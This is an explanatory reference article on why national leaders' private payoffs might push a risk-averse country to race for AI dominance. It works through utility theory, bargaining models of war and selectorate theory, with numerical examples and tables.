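# Leaders' private payoffs and citizens' risk aversion in the race for AI dominance

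## Why would a society prefer a guaranteed share of AI's gains to a gamble on dominance?

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence. Some politicians and researchers expect this work to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking. They also expect that the first country to build it will gain *dominance*, a lead in AI large enough to dictate terms to other states. On that view, the obvious policy is *racing*, which means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival, even if this makes AI less safe or conflict more likely. The alternative is a *guaranteed share*, a settled division of the gains from AI in which each party receives its portion without having to win a race.

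Elementary economics offers a good but limited argument for the guaranteed share, based on ordinary facts about money. The argument treats a country as one person weighing a bet, but a country's leaders may have a very different stake in that bet than the public does.

### Wealth, risk and the certainty equivalent

An extra £10,000 a year matters far more to someone who earns £10,000 than to someone who earns £1 million. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*: each further unit of a good adds less value, or "utility", than the one before. On a graph of utility against wealth, the curve keeps rising but gets flatter, a shape mathematicians call concave.

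The bend makes people cautious. Suppose a decorator can either take a salaried job next year or work for herself, with an even chance of earning £10,000 or £90,000. Self-employment would bring in £50,000 on average, but she would lose her flat in a bad year and spend most of the extra money on luxuries in a good one, so she might well accept a salary below £50,000. The salary she values exactly as much as the gamble is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. Calculating it requires a formula for utility. A common choice is the logarithm, under which tripling wealth always adds the same amount of utility, and falling to a third always removes that amount. The good year pays three times £30,000 and the bad year pays a third of it, so the possible gain and loss in utility are equal. Her certainty equivalent is therefore £30,000, which means she would give up to £20,000 of average income to avoid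 the risk.

A gamble that pays x with probability p and y otherwise has an expected utility of p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y). Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same utility. Someone is risk-averse when the certainty equivalent is less than the average payout. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson gives the example of a risk-averse person who turns down a coin toss that wins or loses £5,000, even though the average loss is zero.

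Logarithmic utility goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate the idea with a pauper who has an even chance of winning $1,000,000 and a rich person willing to buy that chance for $499,999. If having nothing has a utility of 0, the offer 10 and the full million 16, then the gamble has an expected utility of 8 and the pauper should sell, even though the gamble pays a dollar more on average. Buying can also be sensible for the rich person, because the utility of someone with many millions is nearly linear over a gain or loss of one million.

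### Drexler's thousandfold argument

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, applied this reasoning to great powers. Eric Drexler is an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, and the title of his talk plays on "Pareto-preferred", the economists' term for a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. He began with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one's gain is the other's loss. Growth of 50% does little to ease this conflict, because if one side takes nine tenths of the enlarged total, the other ends up poorer than it began. Drexler then supposed that AI multiplies the total by a thousand within the time frame of a single decision. Even a side with a tenth would then be far richer than before, and going from half to nine tenths would add little compared with what both sides had already gained.

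After large growth, taking most of the total adds little utility over an even split. Drexler shows this with graphs, but simple arithmetic shows it too. Suppose each side starts with half of the stock, and measure utility in base-ten logarithms. After a thousandfold expansion, an even split gives each side 1,000 times what it had, a gain of 3. Nine tenths of the total would be 1,800 times the starting amount, a gain of about 3.26. A side that could have the even split would therefore be risking 3 units of utility to win another quarter of a unit. If a failed grab put it back where it started, the grab would be worth trying only if it had more than a 92% chance of success. If the stock grew by only 50%, that threshold would fall to about 41%. Drexler also thinks that "greed brings risk", because a grab provokes a conflict that a fair offer does not, which makes failure more likely.

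Under a strict logarithm, going from half to nine tenths of the total adds the same quarter of a unit of value whether the total has grown by half or a thousandfold. As the total grows, however, the guaranteed share is worth more, so a gamble puts more at risk. Drexler concedes in a footnote to his 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the logarithm is not quite right here. It values a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year the same as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, and most people would care far more about the first. If so, the true curve is flatter at the top than the logarithm, which helps his case, provided that decision-makers judge the whole gain relative to their position today.

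Drexler put numbers on the argument in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). In his example, two powers that cooperate get 95 each, while a contest for domination gives the winner 100 and the loser −100. With those payoffs, a power should compete only if it is at least 97.5% sure of winning. Drexler adds in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) that nobody will be that sure, since even experts disagree about what current and near-term AI can do.

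The whole argument depends on the gap between 95 and 100. Drexler admits in a note to the table that a measure based on material welfare may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". The 2024 essay argues more directly that a huge rise in absolute wealth can soften quarrels over relative status, up to a point, but that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". This is a large exception, because a thousandfold expansion can give everyone a thousand times more energy or housing but not a thousand times more command over everyone else, so the curve need not flatten for someone who wants command.

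### Two powers and ten thousand units

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example of this argument in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the example, the US and China each control 10 units of resources, and both have logarithmic utility. If they race, one achieves dominance and ends up with 10,000 units while the other falls to 1. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000.

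In base-ten logarithms, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so a power that wins with probability p has an expected utility of 4p and a certainty equivalent of 10 to the power 4p. At even odds that comes to 10², or 100 units. Each side would do as well with a guaranteed 100 as with its shot at 10,000, and the deal offers it fifty times that. Two shares of 100 use up only 200 units of the total, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. Forethought calls this remainder the surplus, and it shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

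| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Rival's certainty equivalent | Surplus, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

The leader prefers an even split to racing until the certainty equivalent of racing passes 5,000, which happens when its chance of winning reaches about 92%. By symmetry, both sides prefer the even split when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, some deal is still better for both than racing, but it has to favor the leader. A leader with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of the total.

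Delay also reduces the expected surplus from a deal. If both sides judge the odds sensibly, today's estimate is their best guess at tomorrow's, so new information shouldn't, on average, shift the odds towards either side. But a shift away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal shift towards them increases it. Forethought finds that the leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but that the weaker side can offer it enough of today's larger surplus to settle now. A later section discusses whether anything could make two great powers keep such a bargain.

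These results depend a good deal on the logarithm. With the square root, a gentler curve that Forethought uses in another example, the even-odds gamble is worth about 2,550 units instead of 100, and both sides accept an even split only while their odds lie between roughly 30% and 70%. With a straight line, where every unit counts the same, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units and the deal offers no advantage over it. Any reasonably curved function still favors the deal when the odds are close to even, but the advantage is smaller when the curve is gentler.

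It is also hard to measure how sharply a person's utility curve bends. Stefánsson describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows the problem with inferring this from small bets. If someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, and concave utility is the only reason, then she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so caution over small bets must come partly from something else, such as a special dislike of losses, and it is a poor guide to bets over the world's future. Some philosophers go further and treat a person's attitude to risk as separate from how much she values each outcome. All of this concerns individuals, and it is even harder to say whether a nation has a utility curve at all.

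### The country as a single person

In the example, the US and China are each treated as a single actor with its own odds, holdings and utility function. The case for racing often makes the same simplification. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which criticises that case, reconstructs it as the view that nations should race if racing is in their self-interest. The two sides disagree about what the nation's interest is, but both treat the nation as the one who chooses.

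Research on war has long used this simplification of treating each state as one actor. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that two rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. He used private information and the inability to make binding promises to explain why such states sometimes fight anyway. His first footnote adds that war may also be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population bears its costs. He calls such mechanisms "very important empirically" but sets them aside, and grants that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject.

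Fearon set aside a *principal-agent problem*, which arises when someone (the agent) decides for others (the principals) but has different interests from theirs. A fund manager who collects a bonus in good years and repays nothing in bad ones will take bets that the savers would refuse. The contract is enough to cause this, even if the manager is no bolder and no worse informed than the savers.

A ruler's version of the bonus is the *private payoff*, what the ruler personally gains or loses from an outcome beyond what a citizen does. Winning a race for dominance might bring a longer hold on office, a fortune, or a place in history. Suppose the ruler values victory at 300 in Drexler's table, where a citizen values it at 100, and the other entries stay the same. At even odds the contest is then worth 100 to the ruler, against 95 for cooperation, so the ruler races. The same contest is worth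 nothing to the citizen, who would need more than a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer it to cooperation. Formal models of war include a measure of this kind of gap, the decision-maker's *political bias*, which the next section explains. A private payoff can also favour caution, since a ruler who is comfortable under the present order has a lot to lose by gambling with it.

Researchers and investors, like political leaders, can have something extra at stake. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but very much to researchers and investors "chasing fame and fortune". This is particularly relevant to the United States, where the decision is spread across companies and government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation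 and ability to build powerful AI, but that the military is already buying from them, through awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The White House also has its own official goal, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In China, the top leadership of the Communist Party has the last word over companies and ministries, and in Russia the president does.

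Private interest is already part of the American debate about racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the charge that many prominent promoters of the US–China race story stand to benefit from it directly, through investments, looser regulation and influence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry and see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They concede that some promoters probably believe what they say. A motive to exaggerate a threat does not show that the threat is unreal, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* places both national security and commercial concerns at the center of the race framing. Still, Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's,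 and a ruler's interests can differ from the citizens' in the same way.

The economic argument may be right about what a society should want and still fail to predict what its government will do. The rest of this reference examines when rulers' private payoffs are large enough to make a state act recklessly even though its citizens are cautious, and what can prevent this.

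## How can a leader's private payoff make a cautious country gamble?

War is expensive, so two countries that know roughly how a war would end could both save money by agreeing to that outcome in advance. Fearon calls their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 40 to each on average, so any settlement that gives the first country between 40 and 60 leaves both better off than fighting.

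If the first country's leader gets a private payoff of 30 from the personal glory of victory, war is worth 55 to the leader, and a settlement between 55 and 60 is still possible. If the payoff is 50, war is worth 65 to the leader, and no division of the territory can satisfy both the leader and the other country, which won't accept less than 40. The first country's citizens would still prefer any settlement above 40 to the war.

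This cause of war differs from the ones Fearon studied. In one of those, each side has private information about its strength and a reason to exaggerate it, so they fail to find a settlement. In another, they find one but can't rely on it, because one side would later gain by breaking it. He found a third, a prize that nobody can divide, less convincing, since countries can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that even wars over indivisible prizes are failures of commitment. In all three, the leaders want what their countries want. In an agency problem, both sides may know the right terms and be able to keep them, but the leader who has to sign would rather fight. The political scientist Jason Davis wrote in *War as a Redistributive Problem* (2021) that researchers had only recently begun to explore this possibility in bargaining models of war.

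### Measuring a leader's bias

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) presents a simple model in which two countries each have some wealth and know each side's probability of winning a war. Fighting costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, win or lose, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. On average, a country that goes to war with probability p of winning gains a fraction p·G of its rival's wealth and loses a fraction C + (1 − p)·G of its own.

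The person who decides receives only part of the gains and bears only part of the losses. Someone who holds 1% of the country's wealth but would collect 3% of the spoils has a *political bias*, B, of 3: their share of the gains divided by their share of what is at risk. This person wants war when

B · p · G · (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) · G] · (own wealth)

A leader with a bias of 1 makes the same choice as the country would. The bias depends only on the ratio of the leader's share of any conquest to their share of the country, so a ruler who owns half the country and would take half of any conquest has a bias of 1. The model is written in terms of wealth, but Jackson and Morelli intend the bias to include power, personal recognition, a better chance of re-election and business for friends.

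Suppose both countries have a wealth of 100, the odds are even, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The winner takes 40 from the loser, so each side's expected gain is 20. Its expected loss is 30, which is 10 for the fighting plus 20 for the even chance of losing 40. A leader is therefore tempted to go to war only if B exceeds 1.5. With equal wealth and even odds, the threshold is always 1 + 2C/G, so even a slight bias is dangerous when the spoils are large and fighting costs little. If G were 0.8 and C were 0.05, a bias of just over 1.125 would be enough.

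An unbiased country never wants war if its chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined wealth. Take a country with 300 facing one with 100, and keep G at 0.4. The richer country has three chances in four of taking 40 and one chance in four of losing 120, and both of these average 30. The gains and losses cancel, leaving only the cost of the fighting. The same thing happens at any ratio of wealth, because a richer country wins more often but has more to lose and a poorer victim to rob. The condition for wanting war then simplifies to

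(B − 1) · G · (rival's wealth) / (combined wealth) > C

and the left side is zero when B is 1.

Other odds can tempt an unbiased country to fight. If each side has an even chance of winning regardless of wealth, a poor country has little to lose and a lot to win. If the richer side always wins, it can take the poorer side's wealth without risk. A race that the slightest lead would decide looks more like this second case. Even so, Jackson and Morelli prove that at most one of two unbiased countries will want to fight, whereas both may want to if their leaders are biased. A biased leader will also attack at worse odds. Jackson and Morelli give this as a reason why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies, assuming that democratic leaders are less biased.

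### When a payment keeps the peace

If only one side wants war, the other can offer it something to stay at peace. Jackson and Morelli include territory and trade concessions as well as money in such offers, and give the example of "land for peace" in Israel's 1979 treaty with Egypt. They first assume that a country that accepts an offer will then stay at peace.

In the earlier example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and even odds of winning. Now suppose one has an unbiased leader and the other has a leader with a bias of 2. When C is 0.1 and G is 0.4, C/G is 0.25. The biased leader counts the expected gain of 20 as 40 and subtracts the expected loss of 30, so war is worth 10 to that leader. A payment also counts double, so 5 is enough to persuade that leader not to fight. The unbiased side would lose 10 on average by fighting, so it will pay up to 10 to avoid war. Any payment between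 5 and 10 therefore prevents the war.

If fighting is cheaper, with C at 0.04 so that C/G is 0.1, the biased leader's expected loss falls to 24. War is then worth 16 to the leader, who wants a payment of at least 8. The other side expects to lose only 4 by fighting and won't pay more than that, so the war goes ahead.

With B for the bias of the side that wants war, B′ for the bias of the other side and p for the first side's chance of winning, a payment can prevent war when

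C/G > (1 − p)(B·B′ − 1) / (1 + B·r)

where r is the other side's wealth divided by that of the side that wants war. In the example the right-hand side is one sixth, which lies between 0.1 and 0.25. If both leaders are unbiased it is zero, so any cost of fighting at all leaves room for a payment. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and propose it as one reason why democracies rarely fight each other.

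Payments can fail to prevent war even though the biased leader counts them double too, because a war moves far more wealth than a payment does. A coin toss to win or lose 40 is a fair bet for a citizen, but a very good one for someone who counts gains double and losses once. The leader therefore acts as if they like risk, even if they don't. The other side won't pay enough to match that bet, because it will pay no more than the war would cost it.

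Payments are less reliable when nobody can enforce the peace, because the country that receives one can take the money and attack anyway. The money also makes that country richer and perhaps more likely to win. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, C and G are both 0.1 and the leader who wants war has a bias of 4. A payment of 10 that raises that leader's chance of winning from 50% to 75% leads to war, while a payment of 8 that barely changes the odds keeps the peace. By the same logic, offering a rival advanced computer chips to keep the peace in an AI race would be risky, since the chips would also help it win.

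### Why citizens may want a biased leader

Citizens who can't expect any payments from abroad do best with a leader who shares their interests. When a payment is possible, they may do better with a leader who is known to like war, because that leader can demand more for staying at peace.

Suppose each country can choose a leader with a bias of either 1 or 3, and C and G are again 0.1 and 0.4. Two unbiased leaders keep the peace and neither pays the other. Two leaders with a bias of 3 fight, which costs each country 10 on average. If only one leader has a bias of 3, that leader collects a payment of 10 from the other country without a war. The citizens who chose the biased leader are 10 better off. The other country's citizens lose 10 for certain, which is no worse than the average result of fighting, so they have nothing to gain by choosing a biased leader too. Jackson and Morelli show that,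 as long as neither side is certain to win, there is always a peaceful equilibrium in which at least one country has a biased leader. A voter who hopes for a good deal can therefore sensibly back a candidate who talks of dominance.

The plan can go wrong if citizens choose a leader before they know what the contest will be worth. Suppose G could turn out to be 0.4 or 0.6. A leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 in the first case but starts a war in the second. A leader with a bias of 2 collects 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, without a war in either. Citizens who cared only about the average result would choose the more biased leader if the chance of war was less than one in five. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. They found that a country that can choose its leader always picks one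 biased towards war, and that when power is uneven it may pick one who eventually starts a war, sometimes after a long delay.

A leader's bias can also be below 1. A leader who would lose office after a defeat but gain little from a victory gives extra weight to the losses. In the example with equal wealth, an unbiased leader would fight if the chance of winning were above 62.5%, while a leader with a bias of 0.5 would fight only if it were above 83%. Citizens don't benefit from deliberately choosing such a leader, because the leader would give up more for peace than citizens think it is worth.

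### How large must the private prize be?

In Jackson and Morelli's model, every unit of wealth is worth the same, so the model leaves out the diminishing marginal utility that makes citizens cautious. Including it shows how large a leader's private payoff must be to overcome that caution. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, adds a private prize to Forethought's example, in which dominance brings 10,000 units of resources, losing the race leaves 1, and a deal gives each side 5,000.

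Measured in tenfold increases of wealth, winning is worth 4, losing 0 and the deal about 3.7. Suppose the leader feels the country's fortunes just as a citizen does, but gets an extra b from dominance. Racing is then worth p(4 + b), so the leader races when

b > 3.7/p − 4

At even odds, b has to exceed about 3.4. At 90% odds it has to exceed only about 0.11.

A leader with a b of 3.4 would be as happy leading a world-dominating country with 4 units, less than half of what it has today, as leading one with 10,000 units and no dominance. That is closer to obsession than to ordinary ambition. A leader with a b of 0.11 would give up a little over a fifth of the country's winnings to be dominant, and many politicians might be that vain.

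The same result can be stated in terms of bias, meaning how many times over the leader counts the gain from winning. Compared with the deal, a citizen gains 0.3 by winning the race and loses 3.7 by losing it. At even odds, the leader would have to count the gain about twelve times over to want to race. With a 90% chance of winning, 1.4 times would be enough. If utility were a straight line, any bias above 1 would be enough at even odds, so the curve gives citizens a lot of protection when the race is close and very little when one side is far ahead.

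Because p is the leader's own estimate, private payoffs and overconfidence worsen each other's effects. A leader whose real chance is 50% but who believes it is 90% will race for the smaller prize.

A defeated leader could also lose office, freedom or life, on top of what the country loses. A deal might bring the leader a private benefit that racing would forfeit, such as foreign recognition of the government. The table shows how large the prize for dominance has to be in each case, with the personal penalty for defeat and the private benefit of a deal each worth as much as a tenfold increase in wealth.

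| Leader's other stakes | Prize needed at 50% odds | Prize needed at 70% odds | Prize needed at 90% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.40 | 1.28 | 0.11 |
| Penalty of 1 for losing | 4.40 | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| Benefit of 1 kept under the deal | 5.40 | 2.71 | 1.22 |

The benefit raises the threshold twice as much as the penalty does at even odds, and ten times as much when the leader has a 90% chance of winning. A leader who expects to win has little reason to worry about the punishment for losing, but gives up the benefit by racing, whatever the outcome. Threats are therefore a weak way to restrain a leader who is well ahead, and a benefit the leader would lose by racing works much better.

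These private stakes can also make a leader more willing to race. A ruler may suffer less from defeat than the citizens do. In *Perpetual Peace*, which Davis quotes, Immanuel Kant complained that a ruler could go to war without giving up banquets, hunts or country houses. If defeat leaves a ruler no worse off than today while the country falls to 1 unit, the prize needed to make the ruler race at even odds drops from 3.4 to 2.4. Signing a deal may also harm the leader personally, for instance if hardliners would punish the compromise. At 90% odds, a personal loss of just 0.1 is enough to make the leader race even with no prize for dominance.

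An uneven split helps only modestly. At even odds the rival would accept anything above 100 units, so the ambitious leader's country could receive almost 9,900. That raises the prize needed to race only from 3.40 to 3.99. At 90% odds the rival would settle for about 2.5 units, and giving the leader's country all the rest raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.44. Above these levels, no division of the resources will satisfy the leader, just as no payment satisfies a strongly biased leader in Jackson and Morelli's model. Because the curve flattens, citizens are content with half the resources, and the second half does little to win over a leader who wants something else.

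The exact thresholds depend on the choice of a logarithmic curve. With the gentler square-root curve, a leader at even odds would race if dominance were worth giving up about 64% of the winnings, compared with nearly all of them under the logarithm. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a race kills everyone, which would give the leader another reason to hold back.

### Could a country buy off its own leader?

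If a deal is much better for the country, its citizens could offer the leader part of the gain in return for signing. Davis argues that this possibility undermines the idea that bias causes war. In his model, one group in a country collects the proceeds of war, another collects the proceeds of peace, and the government cares more about the first group. Afterward, the government can tax one group and compensate the other.

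If these transfers cost nothing, the government always chooses peace. Peace leaves a larger total to divide, and the government can give its favourites the same share of it that they would have had of the smaller total after fighting. Davis stresses that this result holds even if the favoured group has ten or a thousand times the influence of everyone else. His groups have logarithmic utility, which makes them averse to risk, so the government would choose peace even if fighting cost nothing, because peace removes the risk.

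War becomes possible again when some of the money is lost in the transfer from the peace party to the war party. In Davis's numerical example, peace is worth 6 to the country, while war yields either 7 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 4. The government gives the war party three times the weight of the peace party, but only 30% of what it takes from the peace party reaches the war party. After a settlement, it would take 4.5 from the peace party and deliver 1.35 to the war party. After a victory, the war party would keep 5.25. The government prefers war, although war leaves the country with a third less than peace on average. If a third of the money arrived instead of 30%, the government would choose peace.

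Losses on transfers therefore have to be large to cause a war on their own. When the government is also unsure how much a war would hurt its rival, even small losses on money taken from the peace party raise the risk that talks fail, because they lead the government to demand more. Davis counts both political embarrassment and the ordinary costs of taxation as such losses. He suggests that the American Revolution illustrates the pattern, though he doesn't present it as proof. Britain's Navigation Acts cost the colonies only about 0.6% of their income, but British policy fell heavily on influential merchants and tobacco growers, and the colonies had few taxes or spending programmes they could use to compensate them.

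His objection to the private-prize argument is serious. Suppose a leader has a b of 5, far above the threshold at even odds. A private benefit of about 0.8 under the deal, which the leader would value as much as a sixfold increase in wealth, would be enough to change this leader's mind. A country whose resources were about to grow 500-fold could easily afford to make one person six times richer. If money were enough to persuade rulers, their private payoffs would hardly ever be decisive.

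Jackson and Morelli had already granted much of this, noting that there would be no war if everyone, leaders included, could pay everyone else and make fully binding promises. The disagreement is about how often such bargains fail, and the best reply to Davis is that rulers and citizens have great difficulty making binding promises. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu rejects the idea that political bargaining should produce efficient policies whoever holds power, mainly because no higher authority can make the people in power keep their promises. A ruler could take the citizens' money and race anyway, and the citizens could stop paying once the ruler had given up the chance of dominance. *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the general point with a laboratory experiment in which players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes for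 the group.

Davis accepts a version of this reply. He writes that a leader who wants to stay in office has to be rewarded after the event, when the people who promised the reward no longer have a reason to deliver it. The leader and the supporters then have a commitment problem of their own, even if transfers between them cost nothing. The leader's goals also matter. Citizens can transfer money, but they can't easily give a leader a place in history, and a ruler who wants command over other countries may accept nothing else. Safety may be easier to provide than glory, but a ruler whose successor will control the police has little reason to trust a promise of a safe retirement.

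## Does a small ruling coalition make dominance more tempting?

Rulers stay in power with the help of supporters, who expect something in return. A president or party chief may therefore judge a race for dominance partly by what it would bring to generals, officials or donors. *Selectorate theory* is the best-known account of how the number of these supporters affects policy. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the theory's mathematical model, which assumes that leaders want above all to keep their jobs.

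The *selectorate*, S, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) apply these terms to several kinds of government. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is a majority or plurality of voters. In a party autocracy, the selectorate is the party's members and the winning coalition is its central committee. A junta needs the support of a critical group of generals and colonels among the officers, and a medieval king needs the support of some of the barons and bishops.

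### Why small coalitions get private goods

A leader can reward supporters with *public goods*, which reach everyone, or with *private goods*, which the leader can reserve for chosen people. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. Ten supporters would rather split the cash, since they would get $100 each. A hundred supporters would get only $10 each and would rather have the public good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this example to explain why governments that answer to few people tend towards corruption and patronage. The preference switches at 50 supporters, when each share of the cash is worth $20, so a leader with more supporters may provide the public good without being any kinder.

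Most leaders provide both private and public goods. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) treat the size of the coalition, W, as the price of private goods, because giving every supporter one more unit costs W. A unit of the public good costs p, however many people enjoy it. The leader gets the most loyalty for the money by spending until an extra dollar on either kind of good would please a supporter equally. With the paper's square-root curves, and leaving taxes aside, the leader then spends p/W times as much on private goods as on public ones. If p is 1,000, a leader with 100 supporters spends ten dollars on private goods for every dollar on public goods, while a leader with a million supporters spends a tenth of a cent. In the full model, public goods also make citizens more productive and so raise tax revenue, which gives even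 a small ruling group some reason to provide them.

### Why their loyalty can be cheap

A rival who wants the leader's job can offer the leader's supporters the entire treasury if they switch sides. But once in office, the rival will build a lasting coalition from the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. A supporter who defects therefore gives up a place in the current leader's coalition for only a W/S chance of a place in the new one.

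A simplified version of the model shows what this is worth to the leader. Suppose the government has revenue R each year and the leader spends m of it on the coalition, all as private goods. Supporters value a dollar due next year at δ dollars today, and for now each dollar counts the same to them. A loyal supporter gets m/W every year. A defector gets R/W this year, then a W/S chance of m/W in every later year. The leader can keep the coalition loyal by spending

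m = R · (1 − δ) / (1 − δ · W/S)

If δ is 0.8 and the selectorate is twice the size of the coalition, the coalition receives a third of revenue. If the selectorate is a hundred times as large as the coalition, the coalition receives about a fifth. Each member can demand less when more people could replace them. Members who care more about the future also get less, because a secure place is worth more to them.

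Diminishing marginal utility makes loyalty even cheaper, because the rival's bribe comes as one large sum. The square-root curve lowers the two shares from a third and a fifth to about 11% and 4%. This curve should make insiders cautious about gambling, but it also lets the leader keep more of the money.

Leaders can keep whatever they don't spend on supporters and use it for palaces, pet projects or a reserve for the next crisis, so even a leader without vanity can have a private payoff. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith emphasize "free resources", such as oil revenue and foreign aid, which a government receives without much work by its citizens. A leader with a large coalition has to spend much of this money on public goods, while one with a small coalition keeps a large part and gives most of the rest to supporters. Tribute from a defeated rival, or profits from state-owned AI, would also be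 free resources.

### Which gains from AI can a ruler reserve?

The theory implies that a ruler with few supporters will care most about the gains from AI that can go to chosen people. These include profits from a dominant AI industry, government contracts, and control of the data centres that supply computing power. They also include rank, since only one country's elite can be the foremost in the world. Stronger state surveillance and control is a more dangerous gain, because it protects the people who command it at everyone else's expense. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AI as capable as people could push societies towards a "despotic Leviathan" by strengthening these powers.

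Cures, cheap goods and scientific knowledge spread more easily. A published treatment can help people outside the country that paid for the research, even in a rival country. But a ruler can still restrict access to many of these benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Bates's account of how many African governments used farm policy to reward supporters. State boards bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and the governments then gave favoured farmers cheap loans, fertiliser, seed and irrigation. A fair price would have helped every farmer, but officials could choose who got the subsidies. A government could similarly ban general access to the best AI models and then exempt its supporters.

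How long the profits last also matters. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models a leading economy and a follower with AI that can replace human workers. Under some assumptions, the technology spreads and the follower catches up. A clique that wins the race then profits for only a few years, so the case for gambling is weak. Under other assumptions, the leader uses its AI more widely, learns from that use and invests the proceeds in more hardware, so a modest lead grows into lasting dominance. This can happen even if AI doesn't rapidly improve itself. The simulations cover a very wide range of assumptions because nobody knows which hold.

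Even a very small coalition may prefer the public good if it is valuable enough. In the example with $1,000, suppose AI made the public good worth $200 to each person instead of $20. Ten supporters would then prefer it to $100 each, and only a coalition of fewer than five would still prefer the cash. A new cure for a disease, for example, would benefit coalition members too, and they couldn't buy it with patronage money if nobody had discovered it. But AI could increase the money available for patronage just as fast. If that money also grew tenfold, a coalition would again need more than 50 supporters to prefer the public good.

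### Sharing out a trillion dollars

This reference's own calculation compares what dominance would be worth to insiders and to ordinary supporters. Suppose victory brings spoils worth $1 trillion in today's economy, on top of the general abundance from AI. Split equally, that is $1 billion each for a coalition of 1,000 supporters, or $10,000 each for a coalition of 100 million. Suppose also that an insider in the small coalition starts with $100 million and an ordinary supporter in the large one with $100,000.

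A deal multiplies everyone's wealth by 1,000. Losing the race leaves wealth as it is today. Winning brings the same thousandfold growth plus the spoils, which also grow a thousandfold. Victory makes the insider 11,000 times richer than today and the ordinary supporter 1,100 times richer. With logarithmic utility, the insider prefers the race to a deal if the chance of winning is above log 1,000 / log 11,000, or about 74%. The ordinary supporter prefers the race only if the chance is above about 99%. The table extends this calculation to other coalition sizes.

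| Supporters | Starting wealth of each | Spoils for each, in today's terms | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $100 billion | 50% |
| 100 | $100 million | $10 billion | 60% |
| 1,000 | $100 million | $1 billion | 74% |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 91% |
| 100 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | 99% |

A small coalition does make dominance more tempting, but even an insider who could become eleven times richer than under a deal should turn down a 70% chance of winning. The spoils also have to be enormous for coalition size to matter this much. If they stayed at a trillion dollars while everything else grew a thousandfold, victory would raise the insider's wealth from $100 billion to $101 billion, and both the insider and the ordinary supporter would want a chance of winning above 99.8%.

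The leader would race at lower odds than the insiders would accept. By the earlier estimate, a leader with a large selectorate might need to hand over only a fifth of the spoils. Each of the 1,000 insiders would then get $200 million and need odds of about 86% to favor racing. A leader who began with $1 billion and kept the other $800 billion would race at odds of about 51%. At odds between 51% and 86%, the leader would want to race and the insiders would want to stop the race.

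Insiders also have to consider whether they would keep their place after the victory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders always want a smaller coalition, and that supporters who don't know how highly the leader rates them usually oppose a purge, because they would lose much more by being dropped than they would gain by staying. They give the example of Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in July 1979. Within a week he gathered the country's leading officials and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led them away one at a time, and the officials who remained cheered. Iraq executed 22 of the 68.

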